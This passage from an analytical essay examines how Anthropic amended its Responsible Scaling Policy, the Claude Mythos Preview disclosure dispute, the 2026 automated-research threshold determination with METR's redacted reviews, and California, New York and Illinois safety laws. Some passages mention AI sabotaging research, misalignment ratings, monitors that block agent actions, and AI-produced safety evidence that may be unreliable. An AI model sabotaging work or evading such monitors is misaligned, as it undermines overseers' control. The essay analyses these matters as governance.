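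| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand | "A minor revision" to a footnote | ASL-3 first applied to a model eight days later |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Gave up the general pledge to pause | "A comprehensive rewrite", with a separate post explaining it | Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally the same day |

In version 2.1, Anthropic dropped a promise it had made in 2023 to define ASL-4, including the tests that would warn that a model was approaching it, before training its first ASL-3 model. Keeping the promise would have required the company to decide what the next dangerous level looked like while no launch depended on the answer. Anthropic explained in the change log that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded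 its safeguards. That is a reasonable point, because a model can be close to the next threshold for weapons and far from the next one for research. But Anthropic could have written separate warning tests for each threshold.

Garrison Lovely, the journalist behind Obsolete, raised the matter on the day Claude Opus 4 came out. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was outdated. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, and Lovely replied that the 2023 promise had also covered the warning tests. He asked what a commitment means "if it can be walked back without public scrutiny". This slightly overstates the secrecy because, as one of his readers pointed out, the change log recorded the decision. But the log is at the back of the policy, and Anthropic left the decision off its updates page. As of May 2026, that page had marked-up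 comparisons for four later versions, but not for 2.1 or 3.0.

If the promise had still been in force, Anthropic would have had to write the ASL-4 tests, delay Opus 4, or argue that the promise did not cover the model because nobody had confirmed that it was over the threshold. Anthropic may well have expected this choice, since it decided at some point after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 that its next top model would have ASL-3 protection.

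From 14 May 2025, version 2.2 narrowed the range of employees whom ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing a model's weights. The earlier wording already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert engineer secretly working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 also excluded an equally skilled engineer who wanted to sell the weights for her own profit, and a less skilled employee whom a foreign state had recruited.

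Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak than through theft. The danger from automated research was sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require anyone to steal the model. The argument about weapons depends on insider theft staying rare, because an employee who put the weights online would permanently give everyone a model without safeguards.

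Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, has said that people disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required protection against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably meets even without one of its main new controls, the limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Version 2.2 settled the question in favour of the lower standard just before Anthropic had to meet it.

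The pause pledge, the best-known promise in the policy, had an exception, which thezvi quotes from version 2. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards". It would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger, including the danger from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic gave up the pledge even though it wrote in 2026 that it had not yet faced a situation in which pausing would let less careful developers set the pace.

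Three narrower promises replaced it. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead of everyone else and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their safety and delay until it does. And if a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything. All three depend on knowing what happens inside other companies, and Anthropic admits it will often lack this information.

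In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests could no longer show that models were safe in biology, but they could not show that the models were dangerous either, and a laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it ended. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, some of the protections in the old policy might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND calls its highest standard for securing model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. It deserves some credit for that, because an easy definition would have kept the pledge's wording while requiring little, and far fewer people would have noticed.

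### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 outsiders claimed that Anthropic had broken the new policy within weeks of adopting it. Anthropic had decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because the model's abilities had increased so much, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 7 April it announced the model and published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the risk that the model might act against its developers' intentions.

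A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argued that this was too late. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) required such an analysis in two situations:

- when Anthropic publicly deployed a model that it considered significantly more capable than any in its latest Risk Report;
- within 30 days of Anthropic determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

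The stronger complaint was about public deployment. Anthropic's launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had been using Mythos for several weeks before the 7 April launch, which extended access to more than 40 further organisations. In the system card, Anthropic cited the rule on releasing a more capable model, which suggests that it regarded the April launch as a public deployment. The post's author saw no principled reason to count giving those organisations access as public, but not giving it to the launch partners.

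One commenter replied that a deployment is public if any member of the public can use the model, and only the chosen organisations could use this one. On this reading, Anthropic published its analysis voluntarily, and the passage in the system card may have been left over from an earlier document or plan. This is the more natural reading of "public", but it would leave version 3.0 without any rule for a model that Anthropic gives only to selected outside companies.

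The 30-day rule is even harder to apply. Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for 42 days when it published the analysis, but the 30 days begin only when it determines that the risk is significantly greater, and it had no deadline for deciding that. It rated the risk from the model's misbehaviour "very low, but higher than for previous models". The post's author could not tell whether this was a significant increase, and thought the details mattered little for catastrophic risk, except as a sign of whether Anthropic could follow its own checklist when the judgements became much harder.

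Anthropic does not appear to have answered the allegation. Seven weeks after the launch, in version 3.3, it revised the rules on these analyses, but no known evidence connects the change to Mythos. Anthropic gave no reason for the revision, and none of the five headings on policy changes in its *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, mentions it. The current rules also leave the disputed points open, since they neither define a public deployment nor specify when Anthropic must assess an internal model. The main difference is that Anthropic now compares a new model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, whereas it previously relied on its Risk Reports. The most likely reason is to avoid repeating work already in its system cards.

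Some forum readers also asked whether Anthropic had timed version 3.0 to suit Mythos, because the new policy took effect the day the company began using the model. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, so Mythos probably did not prompt it. Anthropic could also have avoided the question by deploying the model a day later.

The Mythos dispute shows that a company may not need to amend a rule if the rule is vague enough. Neither side could prove its case, and Anthropic faced almost no consequences for leaving the matter unsettled.

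### Karnofsky's case for changing the promises

Karnofsky defends the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepts significant responsibility for the change and is not sorry about it, because he thinks the early promises were a mistake. He wants companies to get as much safety as they can for a given burden on the business. He argues that a company that makes a rigid promise about a technology it does not yet understand is likely to promise the wrong thing. Staff then work to meet the letter of a rule they think is unreasonable, and their colleagues start to resent safety work in general. In his view, it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but not every change should be hard.

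Karnofsky's best evidence that public goals still force work is Anthropic's effort against jailbreaks. To stop Claude from helping someone make a biological weapon, the company had to build classifiers into its products, keep them fast and cheap, handle complaints from customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and get the partners that also serve its models to follow the same rules. Karnofsky thinks departments with other priorities cooperated because everybody knew that the company had publicly declared the goal and that its leaders supported it. He also describes colleagues arguing about a change to the classifiers by pointing out that Anthropic would have to explain it in its next report. This is direct evidence of a written report affecting safeguards, though it comes from Karnofsky, who designed the new reports.

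He says preparations for ASL-4 went badly. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves by then without pausing, possibly for years. Staff could pursue ambitious measures that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security gradually. He compares the choice to running five kilometres, where he gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than for the world record.

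Karnofsky also rejects the idea that Anthropic should have kept the pledge until it had to choose between pausing and dropping it. He thinks that dropping it then would have taught other developers to scrap their promises as soon as they became inconvenient. He doubts that a unilateral pause would help, because some competitors would treat it as an opportunity, but he accepts that it could be right in some circumstances. In November 2026 Anthropic held back new models though no pledge obliged it to. This supports his view that a company can pause without having promised to, but it is weaker evidence about a company whose chief executive does not want to pause.

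The Frontier Safety Roadmap now has to replace the threat of a pause. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the roadmap's goals by launching some ambitious security research and finishing an internal report on data retention. A harder goal, set in February, was to match or beat everyone in its bug bounty programme at finding jailbreaks by 1 January 2027. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it could. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal as completed on 6 October, after the company compared an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic assessed its own result and might have built the system anyway. Still, outsiders can check a goal with a date and a stated test more easily than a promise to keep risk acceptable.

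### What people had relied on

According to thezvi, essentially nobody argues that Anthropic should pause simply because it once said it would. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it. Critics object that people had believed the promises and acted on them. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the RSP an explicit commitment and invited outsiders to hold the company to it.

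Suppose a researcher turned down an offer from another developer in 2024 because she trusted Anthropic to stop if its safeguards fell behind, or a legislator put off a law for the same reason. When Anthropic changed its policy in 2026, neither could undo the effects of having relied on it for two years.

An Anthropic employee argued in another discussion that updating a policy is completely different from violating it. His examples of serious violations were a knowingly misleading Risk Report, retaliation against someone who reports noncompliance, and going ahead on a marginal-risk argument without the approval of the Board and the Trust. A critic replied that most people had understood the old pledge as a promise not to do something, with no exception if Anthropic publicly changed its mind first. Both are probably right. The policy always allowed amendments, but Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic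 was responsible for giving the impression of a stronger commitment.

thezvi thanks the company for announcing the change in advance, which he considers better than quietly rewriting the policy just before a release. He still thinks it should pay a price for breaking its promises, because developers and governments will find it harder to trust one another. This could weaken the new policy as well. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safety works only if developers believe each other's statements about what they are doing.

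### Amendments that tightened the policy

Amendments can also add obligations. Two months after the rewrite, version 3.2 gave the Trust its powers over outside review, and version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report.

But version 3.4 also reduced the guaranteed audience for the unredacted report from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees. Anthropic explained that the company was growing and that some information was too sensitive to share so widely. Anthropic says this information may be "material to our risk assessment", so most employees may no longer be able to judge part of the reasoning. Two hundred people are still a lot of potential objectors, but the RSP has no rule on how Anthropic chooses them, and a group of senior managers would be less likely to object than a random sample of researchers.

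Overall, the amendments since February 2026 have given the trustees and the public more information and most employees slightly less. None has given anyone new power to stop a release, and the Trust still has only a consultative role in amending the policy.

### What an amendment costs

Loosening a famous promise was difficult for Anthropic and drew criticism. Karnofsky says the process took about a year and a lot of effort, and that the idea that the company can revise the policy at any time is not remotely accurate. The old text stayed in force during that process, and under it Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. According to thezvi, almost all the mainstream coverage of version 3.0 described it as a retreat from the company's core safety promises. Investors do not seem to have minded much, since Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq nine months later.

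The effort and criticism involved in amending a policy bind the company, within limits. If following a rule would delay a product by a month, and changing it would take a year of argument followed by hostile headlines, the company will follow the rule. If following it would stop development for years, as Karnofsky expected of ASL-4, the company will change it. A promise the company can openly amend can therefore lead to better classifiers or a late launch, but it is unlikely to lead to a long pause that the company does not want.

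Amending a policy is also harder when more people notice. Anthropic needed a long public explanation to drop the pause pledge, but it narrowed the insider threats its policy covers in a footnote and announced this in a short paragraph. Most requirements in a safety framework are closer in prominence to the footnote than to the pledge. Repeated amendments may also make later ones easier, because readers who expect amendments will object less. thezvi already regards the policy as containing only "statements of intent".

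A waiting period would make quiet amendments harder. Sweden's parliament has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, so the politicians who propose it cannot be sure of being in power to use it. Anthropic could similarly publish any loosening of the RSP 60 days before it takes effect. Under that rule, both of its 2025 amendments would have come too late for Claude Opus 4, which launched on 22 May, because version 2.1 would have taken effect on 30 May and version 2.2 on 13 July. Karnofsky wants less friction than there was and would probably object that a delay can leave a company stuck with a bad rule. Anthropic could meet most of that objection by letting the Board and the Trust jointly waive the delay if they published their reasons.

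## The automated-research threshold in 2026

On 10 November 2026, as it prepared to go public, Anthropic told investors that it had met the automated-research threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Of the four thresholds in version 3.4, this one has the strictest safeguards recommended by the company, but crossing it does not automatically trigger a pause. The finding is therefore the best test so far of whether a determination has consequences at a company that has dropped its general promise to stop.

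### What counts as crossing it

The threshold covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of leading researchers in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic currently tests only for AI research, which is probably the field that suits current models best and which could bring on all the other dangers sooner.

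Anthropic treats the threshold as met if it determines that either of these is true:

- Its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- AI progress has dramatically accelerated, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

To meet the acceleration condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. It compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Even greater acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues.

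Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, the computing power used for training triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. At double the rate, a company would gain 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year. If its computing power still only tripled, its methods would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of improvement in methods. On the same baseline, a speed-up of 1.5 would give a 27-fold gain, and one of 1.9 about a 65-fold gain.

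Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress. Staff using its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Staff may have overestimated how much AI helped them, and research also depends on things that faster researchers cannot speed up, such as the time an experiment takes to run.

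Anthropic reworded the threshold in April and again on 8 July, a week before the date its next Risk Report describes. The July change addressed a hypothetical case in which AI research becomes harder and progress would fall to half its old pace without AI, but AI tools keep it level. AI would then be doubling the pace compared with a world without it, but progress would not be accelerating. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the two effects might go on cancelling out. It wants to detect the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI makes AI better at an increasing rate, and it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

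The July wording is harder to meet, and its timing invites suspicion, but the change probably made no difference that summer. Anthropic did not then believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), so it would have been below the threshold on the looser reading as well.

### The August Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. The 186-page report describes the company's models as of 15 July, 30 days earlier, the longest delay that version 3.4 allows.

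Two of the report's ratings got worse. Anthropic raised the risk from misaligned AI systems from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months. Classifiers are central to the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic promises to maintain, so this was a lapse in a safeguard in use, whereas the four shortfalls it disclosed in 2024 all concerned tests. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in the report, as it must for departures of this kind.

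The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before, according to rud.is. The best tests of individual tasks had become too easy to be informative, as they already had for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, so the rating depended more on the pace of progress.

Anthropic concluded that its leading indicators pointed to progress accelerating "by less than a factor of 2". Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article on the threshold, that Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought its own models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend since. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a forum post, points out that the report shows capabilities growing faster than linearly while denying that their pace had doubled.

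In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of one of his objections without changing its conclusion.

### METR's two reports

METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's internal data. It published two documents on 5 November, one about the August Risk Report and the other about the position in October.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the Risk Report, Zinner reports. On the ninefold baseline, that is a yearly gain of about 76-fold, compared with the threshold of 81-fold. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration.

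"Less than a factor of 2" was therefore true but unhelpful, since it would also have been true of a factor of 1.1. A reader who knew that the private figures came within 2% of the threshold would have worried more. Anthropic may not have combined its figures as METR did, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July. The August determination was therefore defensible, but it was very close, and the public could not tell how close.

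By October the evidence had become stronger. The main measure is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to findings quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's models had improved on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement was more cautious. It estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

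METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributed most of the current acceleration, with a best guess of about 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up late in 2025 but did not explain why it lasted. METR also saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more information arrived.

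If these findings are right, Anthropic comfortably meets two parts of the acceleration condition. It is more than plausible that automation explains much of the speed-up, and further acceleration is a serious possibility. Only the doubling is in doubt, because the estimate is slightly below two and the interval extends well to either side. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, read her colleagues' report alongside the RSP and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

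An outsider could not have reached these estimates from released models alone. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three unreleased systems, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Without them, thezvi explains, someone could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and had otherwise kept its old rate. The estimates in Anthropic's system cards had already been moving towards METR's. The September card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and a card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7.

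### What Anthropic removed

METR could publish its conclusions but often not the reasons for them. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about risk from the report of about 100 pages that METR submitted. The agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information, and allowed METR to disclose that information had been removed and whether a finding depended on it. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

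The evaluators had seen the following, among other things:

- scores for unreleased models on Anthropic's internal tests;
- the history of its improvements in training efficiency;
- staff surveys and lines of code by team;
- what it spent on running AI agents;
- its forecasts of how future models would score.

They also held about 15 interviews, which excluded some particularly sensitive subjects. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant data altogether. It also removed from the public version the detailed description of what METR had seen, the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the forecasts.

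Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, acknowledged in a post that they made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

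The roadmap argument is good. If one technique had doubled Anthropic's pace, publishing it would probably speed up the whole industry, which METR and Anthropic both fear. But Anthropic would want to keep the technique from its competitors even if it had no concern for safety. Because both motives lead to the same redactions, an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed. Someone other than a competitor could check, and the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company.

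Even so, METR had more freedom than it did a few weeks earlier, when it reviewed another chapter of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The RSP's rules for external review would not allow such a veto.

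### Four statements in sixteen days

Between late October and 10 November, Anthropic changed its public position on the threshold. The table is based on Zinner's comparison of the three versions of the share-offering document and the system card, which was published between the second and third versions.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after the event |
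| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in time before, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" |

The second amendment bases the determination on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Anthropic also removed the filing's statement that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

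The last two statements can both be true. The system card is about one model, which Anthropic did not think was close to replacing its research staff. The filing is about how fast successive models improve, and the policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling that it only expects. Zinner makes a good case for that rule. Benchmark scores show how fast research was going when the model was trained, so a company that waited for them would always decide late. Without the rule, Anthropic could have kept reporting that it was just under the threshold while already working well above it.

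The problem with relying on expectations is that outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. The forecasts that would provide these details are among the material METR could not publish.

Anthropic also did not say who had made the determination. Version 3.4 describes how the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approve a Risk Report, but it has no procedure for deciding, between reports, that the company has crossed a threshold. On the day after METR published, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identified McCandlish as the RSO. If that is correct, Jared Kaplan, who took over from him in October 2024, has handed the post back. The chief executive had been calling for a slowdown since September, and McCandlish wrote on 5 November that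 many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so it is unlikely that either of the two people whose approval mattered most had to overrule the other.

The public first learned the news from a document for investors. Zinner found no announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest entry was the August Risk Report. The RSP did not require an announcement, since Anthropic has to state whether it has crossed a threshold only in its next Risk Report. A company selling shares can be liable for misleading investors, which gives it a separate reason to disclose such a fact promptly.

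### What the policy then requires

The RSP attaches several clauses to the automated-research threshold, and almost all of them turn on words that Anthropic interprets.

A heavily redacted Risk Report needs an external review only if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. In November Anthropic found that it had crossed the threshold, but it didn't name a model and had just denied that its newest release did so. On a literal reading, Anthropic therefore has no highly capable model and could publish a heavily redacted report without an external review.

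Other passages support the opposite reading. Anthropic describes the threshold as "intended to reflect" its definition of highly capable models, and its plans for this threshold include Risk Reports reviewed by at least one credible and disinterested outsider. Anthropic would find it embarrassing to rely on the literal reading if it had just admitted crossing the threshold. If it did rely on that reading, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) could still request a review.

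In Appendix A, Anthropic promises to delay if it has a clear lead. The promise also covers models that it "will imminently develop", so a finding based on expectations could trigger it. But a clear lead is hard to establish. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and reports strong progress, and Anthropic's own three unreleased models show how little outsiders know about what a rival has already trained. Version 2 of the policy treated uncertainty about a model as a reason for more caution, whereas uncertainty about other companies releases Anthropic from this promise.

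The promise to delay to match safer competitors applies only if every competitor with such models can show that the risk is contained. After OpenAI's incidents over the summer, it would be hard to argue that everyone in the industry meets that standard. The third promise in the appendix does not require a delay.

An analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that a particular internal model is significantly riskier. Models 3 and 4 finished training after the date the August report describes. If Anthropic had based its November determination on one of them, the analysis would have been due by 10 December. Because it relied on expected progress instead, the 30 days probably never began.

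**The company's own plans.** Version 3.4 lists what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold:

- complete ambitious research projects on securing its models against the best-resourced attackers;
- reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by looking at their inner workings;
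- find jailbreaks better than the participants in its bug bounty programmes do.

A footnote describes this list as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, not to be taken "as indicating any separate or additional plans", although it looks like the consequences that the trigger test calls for. The Frontier Safety Roadmap already contained this work, and Anthropic had marked the jailbreak goal as complete in October, five weeks before the determination. The determination made the plans more urgent but did not add to them.

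Anthropic had also made progress on monitoring before November. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform, and an automated system checked every action before it took effect, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The system blocked roughly one decision in 47,000, or about 21,000 that month. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. These figures do not show how many dangerous actions both systems missed.

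Anthropic recommends that any developer past this threshold make a strong argument that even the most capable states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also be able to show that no insider, including the chief executive, could do so, and that its models have not acquired dangerous goals. By then, AI systems might be producing much of the evidence about their own safety, so Anthropic wants developers to consider that this evidence may be unreliable. The August report already includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment of misalignment risk.

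Anthropic has not committed to meeting this standard unilaterally. But its Risk Reports must cover, where relevant, whether it believes it meets the standard for any threshold it has crossed. In the next report, due by mid-February 2027, Anthropic will have to write either that it can protect its models from the most capable states, which few security experts would believe, or that it has crossed the threshold without the safeguards it recommends.

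The consequences would have been much heavier under the RSP in force until February 2026. Its corresponding threshold, AI R&D-5, required ASL-4 security, which Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not reach in time without a long pause. Anthropic met the threshold that replaced AI R&D-5 less than nine months after dropping its promise to pause.

### Did the finding change anything?

The most obvious possible consequence of the determination is the pause that Anthropic announced twenty days later, on 30 November. If the determination caused it, the threshold had more effect than most rules that have a formal trigger, even though it had none.

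The evidence connecting the determination to the pause is mainly the timing. On 5 November McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of progress and Anthropic's standing against the RSP, together with new steps on safety and security. Anthropic was therefore linking the threshold to stronger precautions before it had declared the threshold met. But Amodei had already asked the whole industry to slow down in September, when Anthropic's published position was still that it was below the threshold. The same worry about fast progress could have led to both the determination and the pause, in which case Anthropic would have slowed down even without the threshold.

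The veto test provides little evidence, because nobody is known to have wanted to go ahead against an objection. The trigger is weak for the reasons already given, and the amendment test has the worst result. Anthropic replaced the rule that would have bound it before the rule could apply, through a long and public process. It then adjusted the definition a week before it next had to apply that definition.

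The new system did well at exposing Anthropic's claims to outside scrutiny. METR could compare private figures with the published claim, disagree in public about a close call, and estimate the size of the acceleration. Without a written threshold, it would have had nothing definite to compare the figures with. Anthropic had started the work with METR earlier in the year, expecting progress to accelerate, and let METR publish conclusions that made Anthropic's August report look too reassuring. Five days later, Anthropic went further than METR had on the July models and declared the threshold met. If the procedure had been purely ceremonial, Anthropic would probably have kept finding that it was just below the threshold.

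But the fact was less inconvenient than it seems, because Anthropic was telling potential investors that AI was making its research much faster. They could read that as a warning about losing control, and the filing does warn that Anthropic "may lose visibility across certain processes", but they could also read it as a reason to buy shares. The determination would be more impressive if it had placed a real burden on the company, but under version 3.4 the burden was very small. That also made it easier to be honest, which was one of the arguments for the rewrite.

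On the record test, there is one clear change. Between 2 and 10 November, Anthropic went from saying it might soon meet the threshold to saying it had met it, which was the less convenient position. Nobody outside the company knows whether METR's findings, the newest internal models or the advice of Anthropic's lawyers caused the change. The only recorded change to training or release is the pause of 30 November, which Anthropic did not attribute to the RSP.

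The February report could make the connection clearer, especially if Anthropic justifies continuing mainly by pointing to its competitors, because the Board and the Trust would then have to vote on it. To avoid the vote, executives would have to argue that Anthropic's own safeguards contain the risk, shortly after telling investors that they might lose sight of parts of the company's research.

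## Laws and agreements that attach consequences

Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires such a developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This makes the company's own promises legally binding. The legislature set no thresholds or safeguards of its own. It found that these frameworks were already standard practice among major developers but that reporting was uneven, so it made the practice compulsory. According to GovAI, company frameworks also served as a foundation for New York's law and the EU's AI Act.

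### Three state laws

SB 53 places its main duties on companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their frameworks must describe how they approach ten subjects, including setting thresholds, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, and reviewing risk assessments before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Another is internal governance to ensure that the company carries out the rest. These companies must also publish a summary of their assessments and the results by the day they launch a model.

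Suppose SB 53 covered the invented developer with the late test results, and the developer's framework forbade a launch without them. Launching on 1 June would violate SB 53 even if the model turned out to be harmless. The developer would also have to summarise results it did not have, and claiming that the evaluation was complete would break a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements. But it could probably avoid the launch violation by amending its framework on 31 May, because SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a changed framework and a justification.

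New York's RAISE Act is very similar to California's law. The amended text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has slightly stricter content requirements. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A new office in New York's financial regulator can write further rules. Illinois also requires an annual audit, which California and New York do not.

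| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
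| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The New York dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the Illinois dates come from summaries by the law firms Wilson Sonsini (2026) and Latham & Watkins (2026). In all three states, only the attorney general can seek these penalties.

California's legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million before passing the bill, according to the California Legislature's analysis. New York's amendment to the RAISE Act reduced its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The smallest company that SB 53 fully covers earns the law's $1 million maximum in less than a day. Observer reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases for the year to September 2027 total $70.7 billion, which is about $1 million every seven or eight minutes. SB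 53 ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, but it does not specify whether a breach lasting 90 days counts as one violation or 90. The publicity from a state lawsuit would probably hurt a developer more than the fine.

The Illinois audit may be more useful than a higher fine. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it a significant step beyond the other two laws. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), companies will have to show that their processes are "actually operating as intended", whereas before they only had to document them. A summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft adds that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and that a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days and sent to the state. From 2028, outsiders should therefore at least learn that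 an audit took place and who did it. Anthropic's promise of a yearly compliance review has none of these requirements.

### Which Anthropic document the law reaches

An Illinois auditor will compare a company's conduct with the framework the company adopted under the law, and Anthropic's RSP is not that framework. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which made it the first major company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Wu (2025), *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*. Anthropic said the new framework would serve for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the RSP "will remain our voluntary safety policy".

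California therefore cannot fine Anthropic simply for skipping a step that appears only in the RSP. Unless the compliance framework repeats them, the following stay voluntary:

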